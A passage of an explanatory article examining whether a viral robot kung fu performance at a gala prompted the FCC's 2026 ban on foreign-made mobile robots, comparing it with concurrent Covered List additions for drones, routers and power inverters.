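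The official reasons for the restrictions do not suggest that the gala prompted them either. Neither the FCC's public notice nor its fact sheet mentions the performance or Unitree. According to Sidley, the determination begins with the administration's AI Action Plan, which named robotics as an essential technology in July 2025, seven months before the show. The gala may have influenced officials in ways they did not record, but the reasons they gave would have applied even if the robots had not performed.

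The best evidence is the other products the FCC banned. Between December 2025 and July 2026, it added four broad categories of foreign-made equipment to the Covered List.

| Product | Date listed | What counts as foreign | Who can grant an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 22 December 2025 | No definition at first; drones that meet the Buy American standard are exempt until 2028 | Pentagon or Homeland Security |
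| Routers | 23 March 2026 | Any major stage of production abroad, including design | Pentagon or Homeland Security |
| Power inverters | 28 July 2026 | Fails the Buy American standard | Pentagon or Homeland Security |
| Mobile robots | 28 July 2026 | Fails the Buy American standard | Pentagon only |

None of the other three products had drawn attention through a viral performance. The drone ban came before the gala, so the government was already prepared to exclude a whole category of foreign machines. The router ban came exactly five weeks after the gala, much sooner than the robot ban did, so timing alone does not show that the kung fu routine caused the robot ban.

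Power inverters are the most useful comparison because the same group of agencies dealt with them on the same day and gave almost identical reasons, citing a weak supply chain and a cyber risk to critical infrastructure. An inverter is a box that sits beside a solar panel and does nothing visually striking, but like a G1, it has a network connection and a supply chain that runs through other countries.

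The gala could still have had a smaller influence. It gave Fenkell a vivid example for his testimony, and it may have made some members of Congress more willing to support a bill or persuaded officials to deal with robots sooner. Internal emails or notes from the group of agencies could show this, but none have become public.

At the March hearing, Doshi asked the government to extend its rules on Chinese connected vehicles to robots and pointed out that the FCC could act. These suggestions are more likely to have shaped the ban than Fenkell's remark about karate. Sidley found that the ban's definition of a robot borrows from the vehicle rules, though the agencies did not copy the rest of them. The vehicle rules apply only to products linked to China or Russia and take effect in stages, starting with the 2027 model year, whereas the robot ban covered every country and began immediately.
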